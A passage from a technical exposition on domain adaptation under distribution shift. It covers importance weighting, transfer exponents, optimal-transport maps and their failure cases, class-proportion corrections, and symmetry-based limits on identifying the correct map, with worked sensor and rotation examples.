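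Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that falls off more slowly for examples the network already gets right, so that the final boundary does depend on the importance weights. In their experiments, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Dynamic importance weighting instead re-estimates the weights during training. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that it performs strongly on large modern datasets, and they offer a version that needs less computation.

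So weighting can work in large networks, but a developer cannot assume that a weighted loss has had any effect. The evidence for covariate shift is indirect, because Byrd and Lipton, like Zhao and Thrampoulidis, weighted whole classes rather than individual inputs, though the argument about copies of a point applies to both kinds of weighting. Even where weighting works, it adds no information about the correct predictions between and beyond the source examples, which is mostly what a network that already fits all of those examples lacks.

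### The transfer exponent

Effective sample size ignores the labels, so it can greatly underestimate how well a classifier will perform after a shift. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained classifiers on 20,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve and tested them on shifted copies. One shift moved the points 3 standard deviations to the right. By the formula above, the 20,000 training points then had an effective sample size of only two or three. Yet across the two-dimensional tests, the performance of random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, fell by only 0.1% to 2.08%. In the right half of the plane, the correct label depended only on height, so the classifier had already learned the rule it needed for points shifted to the right. In four dimensions, with more complicated labelling rules,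 performance fell by more than 25% in most cases.

What matters, then, is whether a rule that does well on the source can do badly on the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, turn this into a number. Fix a class H of permitted rules, and let the excess error of a rule be its error minus the lowest error in the class:

Δ_s(h) = ε_s(h) − min ε_s(h′), over all h′ in H

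Δ_t(h) is the same quantity for the target. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that every rule h in H satisfies

Δ_t(h)^ρ ≤ C · Δ_s(h)

Taking roots gives Δ_t(h) ≤ (C · Δ_s(h))^(1/ρ). With C = 1 and ρ = 1, a source excess error of 0.001 guarantees a target excess error of at most 0.001. With ρ = 3, the bound rises to 0.1, and halving it would require cutting the source excess error by a factor of eight.

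The exponent reflects how quickly the source thins out near the correct boundary, compared with the target. Suppose the correct label is 1 above 0 and 0 below, and the permitted rules are thresholds. The target is uniform on [−1, 1]. The source has the same density of 1/2 below 0, but above 0 its density is 1.5x², which vanishes at the boundary. A threshold placed at a small t > 0 is wrong between 0 and t. That interval holds t³/2 of the source and t/2 of the target, so the exponent is 3. With t = 0.1, the rule mislabels 5% of the target but only 0.05% of the source, so very few source examples reveal the mistake.

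If the two domains swap roles, the exponent is 1, because a rule with a small error on the uniform distribution has an even smaller error on the other distribution. Distances between distributions are the same in both directions, so they cannot capture this difference. Importance weighting does worse in the harder direction, where the mean squared weight is infinite even though the exponent is finite.

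In the simplest case, without label noise, n source examples are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) target examples, where ρ is the exponent (*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, 2020). With ρ = 3, 10,000 source examples are worth about 22 target examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, for the pairs of domains they consider, no method can guarantee much more than the better of the two samples would give by itself. They also give a method that comes close to this limit without knowing ρ. The exponent can be below 1, and a source example can then be worth more than a target example. This can happen when the source is concentrated around the boundary, as when a laboratory collects mostly borderline cases.

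Using the exponent assumes that the best source rule is also a best rule for the target. This fails in the interval problem, where "x above 0" has a source excess error of zero but a target excess error of 49 percentage points, so no finite exponent exists. Weighting addresses this mismatch between the best rules, while the exponent measures how much scarcity near the boundary hurts when there is no mismatch.

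### Refinements since 2024

A power law only crudely summarizes how source error converts into target error. *Help Me Help You* (2024) replaces it with a curve, the weak modulus of transfer, which gives the largest target excess error of any rule whose source excess error is at most a given amount. An exponent of 3 with constant 1 means the curve lies at or below the cube root of that amount.

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, compute such a curve exactly for training on a mixture that gives the target a share α of the total weight and the source the rest. The density of the mixture at x is αP_t(x) + (1 − α)P_s(x), which is never less than αP_t(x). Under pure covariate shift, a classifier's excess error over the Bayes classifier is therefore at most 1/α times as large on the target as on the mixture. If labelled target examples carry a tenth of the weight,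 an excess error of 0.001 on the mixture guarantees at most 0.01 on the target, however little source data lies near the boundary. But 0.001 is hard to reach when that tenth of the weight rests on only a handful of target labels.

Chen and Feng also allow the labelling rules to differ slightly, with the source boundary tilted by up to τ from the target's. Even unlimited source data then help no more than s²/τ² target examples would, up to a constant, where s is the strength of the source signal in the target's direction. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 examples. More source data locate the source boundary more precisely but give no information about the tilt.

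Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, studies the prediction of a number instead of a class, including when inputs have no upper limit, as with incomes or waiting times. For such inputs, he notes, an older kind of exponent based on the mass of small balls becomes infinite. The paper instead uses the average of P_s(x)^(−γ) over the target, which is large when target inputs often fall where source data are sparse. The largest γ that keeps this average finite limits how fast the guaranteed error shrinks. For example, if waiting times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 in the source and 2 in the target, the limit is γ = 1/2. For a one-dimensional function with bounded slope, the guaranteed squared error then falls roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−2/3) without a shift. Reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much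 data with the shift and 32 times as much without it.

*Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, smoothness does not make up for thin data, even though a very smooth function can be estimated from fewer points. If the exponent, as that paper defines it, is poor, the rate remains poor no matter how many bounded derivatives the function has.

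The theory has also produced practical methods. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) extends the exponent to problems with a fixed ceiling on one kind of error, and tests the resulting method on detecting heavy rain. The training data had 40 examples of each class from the target location and between 50 and 950 of each from another place. The method kept false alarms close to the 10% ceiling and beat training on the target data alone when the other place was informative, and did about as well as the target data alone when it was not. However, it needs the 80 target labels, which a developer in the unsupervised setting would not have.

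### Inputs that the source never produces

If the source puts no probability on some region, the density ratio there has a zero in the denominator. The weighted average over source examples then leaves that part of the target out, with nothing in the calculation to signal the omission. The complete equation has a second term:

ε_t(h) = E_s[ w(x) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} ] + P_t(x is outside the source support and h(x) ≠ y)

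Source data do not determine the labels of target inputs outside the source support, so the second term can be anything from zero to the share of target inputs that fall there. If that share is 5% and the weighted average is 3%, the target error is between 3% and 8%. A developer may be able to accept this range when the share is small. When the supports do not overlap at all, the target error can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

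A more flexible model does not help here, as a small version of the two-worlds argument shows. In the interval problem, suppose the whole source now lies on [−1, 1] and the whole target on [1, 3], and the model can learn any rule that assigns 1 between 0 and some endpoint b. The correct rule, b = 2, is available, but every b from 1 to 3 fits the source perfectly. The target error is zero at b = 2 and 50% at b = 1 and b = 3. An arbitrary preference in the learning algorithm determines which of these rules the developer gets.

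In practice, very thin overlap is no better than none. A source distribution N(0,1) and a target distribution N(6,1) overlap everywhere, but half the target lies above 6, where a source example has about a one in a billion chance of falling. A domain classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs almost without error is a warning sign. The odds it gives for the target domain are then close to zero for nearly every source example, so few source examples have much influence after reweighting.

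Transfer can succeed even when the source and target supports are separate. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the source inputs lie on one sphere around the origin and the target inputs lie on another of a different size. Each permitted rule is a flat boundary through the origin. Such a boundary cuts off the same fraction of both spheres, so a rule makes mistakes equally often in both domains. The transfer exponent is 1 with constant 1, although the domains share no inputs and every density ratio is useless.

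This works only because the boundaries are restricted to those through the origin, and a developer cannot confirm from unlabelled inputs that this restriction is right. It amounts to assuming that scaling one sphere to the size of the other preserves the labels. Importance weighting cannot use this assumption, because it changes how much each source example counts without moving it. Moving the examples requires a map, and a developer who does not know the scaling in advance has to estimate it from the two sets of inputs.

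## Estimating the map by optimal transport, and when the cheapest map is wrong

Many maps can carry one set of inputs onto another, so any method for estimating T needs a rule for choosing among them. Courty and colleagues choose the map that moves the inputs as little as possible. Optimal transport is the study of such maps, and it dates to 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of earth into a hole with the least effort.

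### From two samples to a coupling

The developer has n_s labelled source inputs and n_t unlabelled target inputs, but not the distributions they came from. The method therefore uses empirical distributions, which put probability 1/n_s on each source input and 1/n_t on each target input. It then computes a cost matrix C, where C_ij is the cost of moving source input x_i to target input x′_j. Courty and colleagues use the squared Euclidean distance, ‖x_i − x′_j‖², because it gave the best average results in their tests.

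Monge's problem is to find the map with the lowest average cost among all those that align the input distributions:

minimise E_s[ ‖x − T(x)‖² ] over all T with T#P_s = P_t

A map has to send each source input to a single place. If there is one source input and there are two target inputs, no map can cover both. Leonid Kantorovich's later version of the problem lets an input split its probability, or mass, among several destinations. It looks for a coupling γ, a table in which γ_ij is the mass that moves from x_i to x′_j:

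minimise Σ_ij γ_ij C_ij, where each row of γ sums to 1/n_s and each column to 1/n_t

The row sums ensure that all the mass at each source input is moved, and the column sums ensure that each target input receives its full share. When the two samples are the same size, at least one optimal coupling pairs the inputs one to one.

Suppose a healthy and an ill patient gave readings of 0 and 4 on the old sensor, and two new patients give 3 and 7 on its replacement. Matching 0 with 3 and 4 with 7 gives a total squared distance of 9 + 9 = 18, while matching 0 with 7 and 4 with 3 gives 49 + 1 = 50. Optimal transport selects the first matching because it has the smaller total. This matching preserves the labels and recovers the offset of 3 without assuming that the fault was a constant offset.

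Exact solutions are slow to compute for large samples, and they follow every accident of the data. Entropic regularisation, which Marco Cuturi introduced, adds a second term:

minimise Σ_ij γ_ij C_ij + λ Σ_ij γ_ij log γ_ij

The new term is lowest when the mass is spread evenly, so a larger λ spreads each source input's mass over more target inputs. A fast algorithm solves this version by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both have the right sums. But if λ is very large, each source input's mass is spread equally over all target inputs, and all the moved inputs land on the target's average.

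So far the coupling ignores the source labels. Courty and colleagues add a third term to make use of them, in one of two forms. The group-lasso form penalises

η Σ_j Σ_c ‖γ_(c,j)‖

where γ_(c,j) lists the masses that target input j receives from source inputs of class c, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Its purpose is to make each target input draw its mass from one class only. The Laplacian form instead keeps source inputs of the same class close together after the move if they were close before it.

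Finally, each source input moves to the weighted average of the target inputs it was matched with:

T̂(x_i) = Σ_j γ_ij x′_j / Σ_j γ_ij

If the transport plan sends three quarters of an input's mass to a reading of 5 and one quarter to a reading of 9, the input moves to the weighted average, 6. The input keeps its label, and the developer trains a new classifier on the moved examples.

Courty and colleagues tried this on twelve pairs of photograph collections showing ten kinds of object. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example averaged 28.5% accuracy without adaptation. Accuracy rose to 36.7% with exact transport, 42.3% with entropic regularisation and 47.7% with the group-lasso term as well. However, they chose λ and η using target labels, which are unavailable in the unsupervised setting. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods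 and also tuned them without target labels. The entropic and class-regularised versions of transport then lost up to 10% in accuracy.

### Which maps can be the cheapest

Optimal transport makes the map recoverable by assuming that the true map is also the cheapest one. Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that when the cost is squared Euclidean distance, the source distribution has a density, and both distributions have finite variance, there is exactly one cheapest map, and it is the gradient of a convex function. Under these conditions, the assumption holds exactly when the true map is such a gradient.

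For a linear map with a shift, T(x) = Ax + b, the function would have to be ½xᵀAx + bᵀx. Its gradient is Ax + b only if the matrix A is symmetric. It is convex only if A is also positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀAv is never negative for any vector v. Pure shifts satisfy both conditions, as do stretches of each coordinate by a positive factor. Reflections are symmetric but not positive semidefinite, and rotations in the plane fail at least one of the conditions. Courty and colleagues prove a matching result for finite samples. If every target input is exactly Ax + b for some source input x, and A is symmetric and strictly positive definite, exact transport pairs every source input with its own image.

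Suppose n points are evenly spaced around a circle and all rotate by an angle θ. Matching each point with its own image moves it through θ, while matching it with the image of the neighbour behind it moves it through the difference between θ and 360/n degrees. The second distance is smaller once θ exceeds 180/n degrees, so optimal transport then picks the wrong matching. This happens beyond 45 degrees with 4 points and beyond 1.8 degrees with 100.

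The lowest-cost map can reproduce the target inputs exactly and still give many of them the wrong labels. Suppose the source inputs have two independent, normally distributed coordinates with standard deviations 2 and 1, so that they form a cloud twice as wide as it is high. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. The target is the same labelled cloud rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating the source onto the target has an average cost of 10. Halving the width and doubling the height produces the same target distribution at an average cost of only 2, so optimal transport selects that map. The moved labels then depend on the horizontal coordinate, but the true target labels depend on the vertical one, so the retrained classifier is right only half the time.

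For a 40-degree rotation, the true map has a transport cost of 2.3 and the optimal transport map has a cost of 0.8. Adapting the classifier with the optimal transport map gives an error of 19%, worse than the 13% without adaptation. If the label had been the sign of the second coordinate, the same map would have reduced the error from 33% to 19%. The unlabelled inputs are identical in the two cases, so the developer cannot use them to decide whether to adapt.

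A general bound on the target error allows for this failure. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, show that under certain conditions on the loss and the cost, and leaving out sampling error,

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + W(P_s, P_t) + e*

W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving one input distribution onto the other. The last term, e*, is the lowest combined error of any single permitted classifier, and computing it again requires target labels. If the moved examples replace the source, W is close to zero for any aligning map, right or wrong, so the bound then depends on e*. In the 90-degree example, the moved labels and the true labels disagree on half the inputs, so e* is at least one half.

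### The two-moons experiment

A map can mismatch individual points and still be useful, because matching two inputs of the same class does no harm. Courty and colleagues tested this with two interlocking crescent-shaped classes, called moons. The source had 150 points per moon, and the target was a new sample of the same size, drawn from the same shapes and rotated. They used a support vector machine (SVM), which can learn curved boundaries, and averaged its error on 1,000 further target points over 10 runs.

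| Rotation | SVM without adaptation | Exact transport | Transport with group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20° | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 30° | 24.0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 40° | 31.2% | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 50° | 40.0% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| 70° | 76.4% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| 90° | 82.8% | 50.7% | 50.8% |

No rotation satisfies Brenier's condition, yet transport helped a great deal at small angles, where most of the wrong matches were between points in the same moon. The group-lasso term, which uses the source labels, made a large difference between 20 and 40 degrees but hardly helped from 50 degrees on.

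At 90 degrees both versions were right about half the time. Courty and colleagues call this natural, because a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction would have produced a similar set of points with the labels swapped. Such symmetries are a general cause of wrong maps, whatever rule a method uses to choose a map.

Lalou and colleagues provide a broader test on simulated data in two dimensions, with a different kind of change in each row:

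| Change in the target | No adaptation | Exact transport | Linear transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional shift | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Covariate shift | 88% | 72% | 73% |
| Flip across a diagonal | 19% | 2% | 18% |
| Label shift | 85% | 57% | 73% |

The figures are accuracies. Under conditional shift, exact transport did as well as training on target labels. Under covariate shift, the correct label at each location stays the same, so moving the examples can only take them away from where their labels are correct. The flip is a reflection, which the cheapest map cannot reproduce, so exact transport mislabelled 98% of the inputs.

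Linear transport, the method of Flamary and colleagues, performed worse than exact transport in the first row but did less damage in the others. It also had the best average rank of all 20 methods across eight real datasets. A restricted map can go wrong in fewer ways, which matters when the kind of shift is unknown.

### When the class proportions differ

Unequal class proportions contribute to the drop under label shift whatever the cost function, because they limit couplings just as they limit maps. If 50% of source patients are ill but 80% of target patients are, every coupling sends at least 30% of the total mass from healthy source patients to ill target patients.

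In the earlier example with two bell curves, healthy readings follow N(0,1), ill readings follow N(4,1), and the sensor has not changed. In one dimension the optimal transport map keeps the inputs in order, so it sends the source median, 2, to the target median, 3.68. This moves the boundary between the classes to 3.68, which misses 37.5% of the ill patients and gives a total error of 30%. Leaving the threshold at 2 would have kept the error at 2.3%.

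Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, studied the same problem in real cells. They used labelled cells separated from their tissue to identify cell types in intact tissue, which was measured with a different technique. One rare type had too little mass, so transport found only 5% of its cells, although every label of that type was correct. For the type with the most mass, transport found 95% of the cells, but only 19% of the cells it labelled as that type belonged to it.

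Poor features were not the main cause. On identical features, a vote among the nearest source cells found 29.5% of the cells of one rare type, whereas three separate transport programs found between 1% and 2%. When a type was short of mass, its cells went mainly to the largest source class in 30 of 33 cases, and never mainly to the most similar one. The wrong labels had about 85% of the normal confidence, so a developer who checks the coupling for signs of doubt will probably miss the errors.

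### Correcting the proportions

The direct repair is to change how much mass each source example carries. Instead of 1/n_s, an example of class y gets

P_t(y) / n(y)

where n(y) is the number of source examples in that class. With 50 ill and 50 healthy source patients and a target that is 80% ill, each ill example gets 0.016 and each healthy one 0.004. The ill examples can then supply the full 80%. When Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues used the true target proportions in this way, the share of cells with the right label rose from 39% to 72%, and the F1 score averaged over cell types rose from 0.322 to 0.623. The correction is not harmless everywhere, though. For the types that had plenty of source examples to begin with, the share of cells found fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

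Another repair, unbalanced transport, relaxes the row and column sums and penalizes deviations from them. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) applies it to targets that lack some of the source classes, so that examples of the missing classes can send out little or no mass. Relaxing the sums frees mass but doesn't determine which class should receive it. In tests by Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues on photographs of household and office objects, the most relaxed version raised the share of inputs found in the undersupplied classes by 21 percentage points, while using the true proportions raised it by 37.

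The true proportions are normally unknown. *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift* (Redko, Flamary and colleagues, 2018) estimates them by choosing the class weights that bring the reweighted source as close as possible to the target in Wasserstein distance. The paper proves that the answer is unique and correct if P(x|y) is the same in every domain and no class is a mixture of the others. But if P(x|y) has not changed, the developer does not need a map. If a new sensor also reads slightly too high, the method can fit the higher readings by raising the estimated proportion of ill patients.

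Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues measured how much this matters. On the cell data, where the measuring technique had changed, three standard estimators that assume P(x|y) is unchanged closed between 5% and 18% of the accuracy gap. Estimating the proportions from a first round of nearest-neighbour labels closed 69%. On the object photographs, the method of Redko, Flamary and colleagues did best, closing 59% of the gap. An estimate that moved only 30% of the way from the source proportions to the target proportions still gave half of the possible gain.

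### Transporting inputs and labels together

Joint distribution optimal transport, or JDOT, drops the separate step of moving the source examples. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, add the labels to the cost of matching a source example (x, y) with a target input x′:

α‖x − x′‖² + L(y, f(x′))

The target label is unknown, so the method uses the prediction f(x′) of the classifier being trained in its place. L is the loss when the prediction differs from y, and α sets the weight of distance relative to labels. Training alternates between two steps. The method finds the lowest-cost coupling for the current f, then holds that coupling fixed and trains f to give each target input the labels of the source examples matched with it.

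Their guarantee requires a labelling function f* that does well in both domains and rarely gives different labels to inputs that the coupling matches at a short distance. They call the second property probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. Apart from sampling error, the bound on the target error is

W(P_s, P_t^f) + ε_s(f*) + ε_t(f*) + kMφ(λ)

P_t^f is the target distribution with predicted labels, and W uses the joint cost. The last term bounds the error added by matched pairs that break the second property. In it, φ(λ) bounds how often the labels of a matched pair differ by more than λ times the distance between its points, and k and M are constants. JDOT minimises only the first term.

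JDOT does not remove the problem of unequal class proportions. The label cost can fall to zero only if f predicts each class as often as it occurs in the source, so with a 50/50 source the method favours a 50/50 split even when the target is 80/20. In Lalou and colleagues' simulations, JDOT was 82% accurate under conditional shift and 58% under label shift, almost the same as exact transport. According to *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026), some later versions relax the constraints on the coupling's row and column sums, partly to avoid a bias when the coupling is computed from small batches of data.

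### Matching whole classes

If the inputs within each class have moved and the class proportions have changed too, the developer has to estimate both changes at once. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Match and Reweight Strategy (MARS) for this case. MARS first divides the target inputs into as many clusters as there are classes and treats each cluster's share of the inputs as a class proportion. It then uses optimal transport to match whole clusters with whole source classes, which gives each cluster a label. Finally, it reweights the source examples to the estimated proportions and learns features in which the reweighted source and the target are close.

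This works if the clusters are the classes and the cheapest matching pairs them correctly. The second condition is called cyclical monotonicity. For some distance D between distributions, and every way σ of reordering the classes, it requires

Σ_y D(P_s(x|y), P_t(x|y)) ≤ Σ_y D(P_s(x|y), P_t(x|σ(y)))

Optimal transport matches the classes correctly when every source class is closer to its own target class than to any other. It fails if the average healthy reading moves from 0 to 5 while the average ill reading moves from 4 to 1. The squared distances between averages then add up to 25 + 9 = 34 for the correct matching and 1 + 1 = 2 for the swapped one.

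Matching classes tolerates larger rotations than matching points, because there are fewer classes to confuse. By the same calculation as for points on a circle, K evenly spaced classes can turn by up to 180/K degrees before the cheapest matching fails, which is 90 degrees for two classes but only 18 for ten. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues say they cannot check the condition, because doing so requires the target classes.

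Their results vary accordingly. In one test of transfer from computer-generated to real images, with unequal class proportions, the unadapted classifier correctly identified an average of 81.5% of each class. Aligning the features without reweighting lowered this to 68.8%, while MARS with clustering raised it to 91.8%. With a different set of proportions, MARS scored 73.9%, below the unadapted classifier's 78.4%.

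The method OSTAR (Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight) leaves the features as they are and learns a map between them. Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, train one neural network to move all the source classes, and estimate the target proportions at the same time. Among the maps for which the moved and reweighted classes add up to the target's input distribution, they look for the one with the lowest total cost over the classes. They prove that the solution is unique, matches every class correctly and recovers the true proportions, under four assumptions:

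- The source classes do not overlap in the learned features.
- The cheapest map sends each source class, whole, onto a single target class.
- The classes satisfy cyclical monotonicity.
- No target class is a mixture of the others.

A developer can check the first assumption with source labels. The second and third are about where the target classes lie, so the proof replaces the original assumption about the map with assumptions about classes the developer still cannot see.

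On the same kind of image data, again with unequal class proportions, OSTAR raised the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over classes, from 42.5% to 49.1%. Adding information maximisation, which trains the network to make confident predictions on target inputs and to use all the classes about equally often, raised it to 58.8%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from something other than transport. The preference for equal use suited this test because Kirchmeyer and colleagues had removed examples from source classes and left the target fairly balanced. On a target split 80/20, it would push the predictions away from the true proportions.

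A few target labels can rule out wrong matches directly. Courty and colleagues (2015) gave the group-lasso version three labelled target examples per class on the object photographs. Average accuracy was 46.6% when they used these labels only to train the final classifier, and 55.6% when they also set an infinite cost on matching a labelled target example with a source example of another class.

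## Why matching the inputs may not find the right map

Many maps can align the input distributions perfectly, and some of them attach the wrong labels. Optimal transport selects one map on the assumption that the right one moves the inputs the least overall.

Matching the inputs can produce the wrong map even for the sensor that reads 3 units too high. The true map, x + 3, sends the healthy group from N(0,1) to N(3,1) and the equally common ill group from N(4,1) to N(7,1). The map 7 − x sends the healthy group to N(7,1) and the ill group to N(3,1). Both maps produce the same target inputs, an equal mixture of N(3,1) and N(7,1), so the developer cannot use unlabelled readings to tell which map is right, however many they collect. Both maps also move the classifier's threshold to 5, but 7 − x makes the classifier label patients ill below the threshold instead of above it, which raises the error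 from 2.3% to 97.7%.

The least-cost rule would select x + 3, which is right for this sensor. It would also select x + 3 for a replacement sensor that counted down instead of up. The true map would then be 7 − x, and the error would be 97.7%.

### Every extra map comes from a symmetry

The map 7 − x reflects the source readings with S(x) = 4 − x and then adds 3. The reflection swaps the two groups but leaves the overall distribution of readings unchanged. A map that carries a distribution onto itself is a symmetry of that distribution. If the map is also continuous and invertible, researchers call it a measure-preserving automorphism. The identity is a trivial symmetry of every distribution.

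Any two invertible maps that align the same domains differ by a symmetry. For linear maps the proof takes two lines. Let T₁ and T₂ both carry P_s onto P_t, and let S = T₁⁻¹T₂. Then

T₂ = T₁S

S#P_s = T₁⁻¹#(T₂#P_s) = T₁⁻¹#P_t = P_s

So S is a linear symmetry of the source inputs. If the identity is the only such symmetry, T₁ and T₂ are the same map. Any other symmetry S, combined with the true map T, gives a second aligning map, TS. This proof follows Gulrajani and Hashimoto, and it works for any family of maps that contains the inverse of each member and the composition of any two. A larger family has more possible symmetries to rule out.

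A symmetry S makes the map TS spurious only if S sends some inputs to ones with a different P(y|x). Otherwise, TS preserves the labels as well as T does. For example, suppose each patient's record also contains an irrelevant measurement, distributed symmetrically around zero. Flipping its sign is a symmetry that doesn't change any diagnosis.

A map that aligns the domains can be wrong even if it is the only one that does, because no aligning map preserves the labels when the class proportions differ between the domains. The results below all assume that some label-preserving map aligns the domains, and concern when the data are enough to identify it.

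### Conditions that rule out linear symmetries

For orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections about the origin, Gulrajani and Hashimoto use the matrix of second moments, M = E_s[xxᵀ]. An orthogonal symmetry S leaves M unchanged, so M = SMSᵀ. If v is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ, then

M(Sv) = SMSᵀSv = SMv = λ(Sv)

so Sv is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. When all the eigenvalues are distinct, Sv can only be v or −v. It cannot be −v if the inputs are lopsided along v, meaning that vᵀx and −vᵀx have different distributions. With distinct eigenvalues and a lopsided distribution along every eigenvector, the identity is therefore the only orthogonal symmetry.

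The earlier cloud of points, with standard deviations of 2 across and 1 up, has distinct eigenvalues, 4 and 1, but it is symmetric in both directions. If the target is the same cloud turned by 90 degrees, four orthogonal maps align the two: a quarter turn each way and two reflections. Two of these maps preserve every label, and the other two reverse them all.

General linear maps can also stretch and shear. A standard step called whitening rescales the inputs until M is the identity matrix, and every linear symmetry of whitened data is orthogonal. But whitening also makes all the eigenvalues equal to 1, so the argument from distinct eigenvalues no longer works. Gulrajani and Hashimoto turn to the third moments instead. In the simplest case these form a table with three indices, E_s[x_i x_j x_k], which measures how lopsided the data are. A CP decomposition writes the table as a weighted sum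 of simple pieces:

Σ_r w_r a_r ⊗ b_r ⊗ c_r

Here a_r, b_r and c_r are vectors of length 1. Suppose that only one such decomposition exists, that no two weights w_r are equal, and that the table has full rank. A symmetry S turns each a_r into Sa_r but leaves the table unchanged. Since the decomposition is unique and its weights are all different, Sa_r = a_r for every r. The vectors a_r span the whole space, so S is the identity.

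Some standard models of text meet these conditions. If each document has one topic and no two topics are equally common, every linear symmetry leaves each point in the space spanned by the topics unchanged. In the sensor example, 7 − x aligns the readings because ill and healthy patients are equally common. If 30% of the patients in both domains were ill, x + 3 would be the only map of the form ax + b that aligns them.

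Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves a similar result for mixtures of bell curves in any number of dimensions. For almost every choice of means, covariances and weights, the identity is the only linear map, with or without a shift, that leaves the mixture unchanged. But it takes more data to rule out other maps when the mixture is nearly symmetric. In one family of examples, a statistical test needed 29 observations to tell the true model from a competitor when the mixture was far from symmetric, and 29,211 when it was close. A developer whose patients are 49% ill has a unique linear map in theory but would need a very large sample to find it.

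### Testing a dataset for symmetries

The third-moment conditions are hard to check on real data. Estimates of third moments are noisy, and computing the decomposition is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. Gulrajani and Hashimoto therefore designed a test called CERTIFY, which needs only the source inputs. It works as follows:

1. Whiten the inputs and split them into several parts.
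2. Apply a random orthogonal transformation R to one part.
3. Run any algorithm that looks for an orthogonal map from an untouched part to the transformed part.
4. Repeat with new transformations and record how far the answer falls from R each time.

If the data has a symmetry S, inputs transformed by R have the same distribution as inputs transformed by RS. No algorithm can then return something close to R more than half the time, unless S is close to the identity. If the algorithm's output is within ε of R along each coordinate in more than half of all runs, no symmetry can move an input of length 1 by more than 2ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

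They ran the test on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, after reducing each image to 32 numbers. At 95% confidence, any two linear maps that align the data send an image of length 1 to points at most 0.56 apart. The median distance from a digit to the nearest one with a different label was 0.51, so the bound was slightly too loose to be useful. With a million images, most of them distorted copies of the originals, the bound fell to 0.16. At that distance, all aligning linear maps should give a typical digit the same label, although digits unusually close to another class could still get different labels.

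CERTIFY covers linear maps only. It also leaves open whether the true map is linear, which source inputs cannot show.

### Estimating the worst case over maps

When several maps align the domains, a developer can still ask how much they disagree. Let h_s be the source classifier and h any classifier for the target. Gulrajani and Hashimoto prove that

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h_s) + max over T of P_t( h(x) ≠ h_s(T⁻¹(x)) )

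where the maximum runs over all the aligning maps in the family. One of these maps is the true one, and the source classifier moved with it has error ε_s(h_s). The error of h can exceed that only by as much as the two classifiers disagree, which is at most the maximum. In the sensor example, the rules "ill above 5" and "ill below 5" disagree about every patient. Any h must then disagree with one of them on at least half the patients, so the bound cannot go below 52.3%. A developer who saw that figure would know not to trust either map.

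Nobody can list all the aligning maps that a neural network could represent, so the practical version, Worst-case Over Maps (WOMP), trains the mapping algorithm several times from random starting points and takes the maximum over the results. This maximum is only an estimate and no longer a guarantee. If every run ends at the same spurious map, the runs agree with one another and the estimate is too low.

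Gulrajani and Hashimoto tested WOMP on models trained to transfer digit labels from MNIST to USPS, a collection of digits from American mail. They chose models whose encoders need not be invertible, because ambiguity affects these more. For each of three kinds of network, they trained 16 models and kept the eight with the best alignment. Across the three kinds, the alignment loss on held-out data did not track target accuracy at all. WOMP ranked the three kinds correctly without any target labels, and its lower bounds on accuracy held. In a separate test with red source digits and green target digits, WOMP also distinguished good choices of network depth from bad ones, while the alignment loss did not.

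Training a classifier to minimise the WOMP estimate brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. On the coloured digits, the average gap between the two fell from 0.66 to 0.10. On a harder task, from photographs to quick drawings of ten kinds of object, it fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The experiments are small and deliberately simple, but they show that a developer who selects a model by how well it aligns the inputs can easily select a bad one.

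### Why curved maps are worse

In the sensor example with 30% of patients ill in both domains, x + 3 is the only linear map that aligns the inputs. If the developer also allows curved maps, a second map aligns them perfectly by sending the highest source reading to the lowest target reading, the next highest to the next lowest, and so on. The classifier moved with this second map is wrong about 60% of the time.

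Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, prove that any distribution whose density is continuous and positive throughout a region without holes has a continuous symmetry other than the identity. To construct one, they replace the first coordinate of each input with its rank, as a fraction between 0 and 1, then replace the second with its rank among inputs with the same first coordinate, and so on for the rest. The result is uniform on a cube. They then reflect the cube through its centre, which leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, and undo the ranking.

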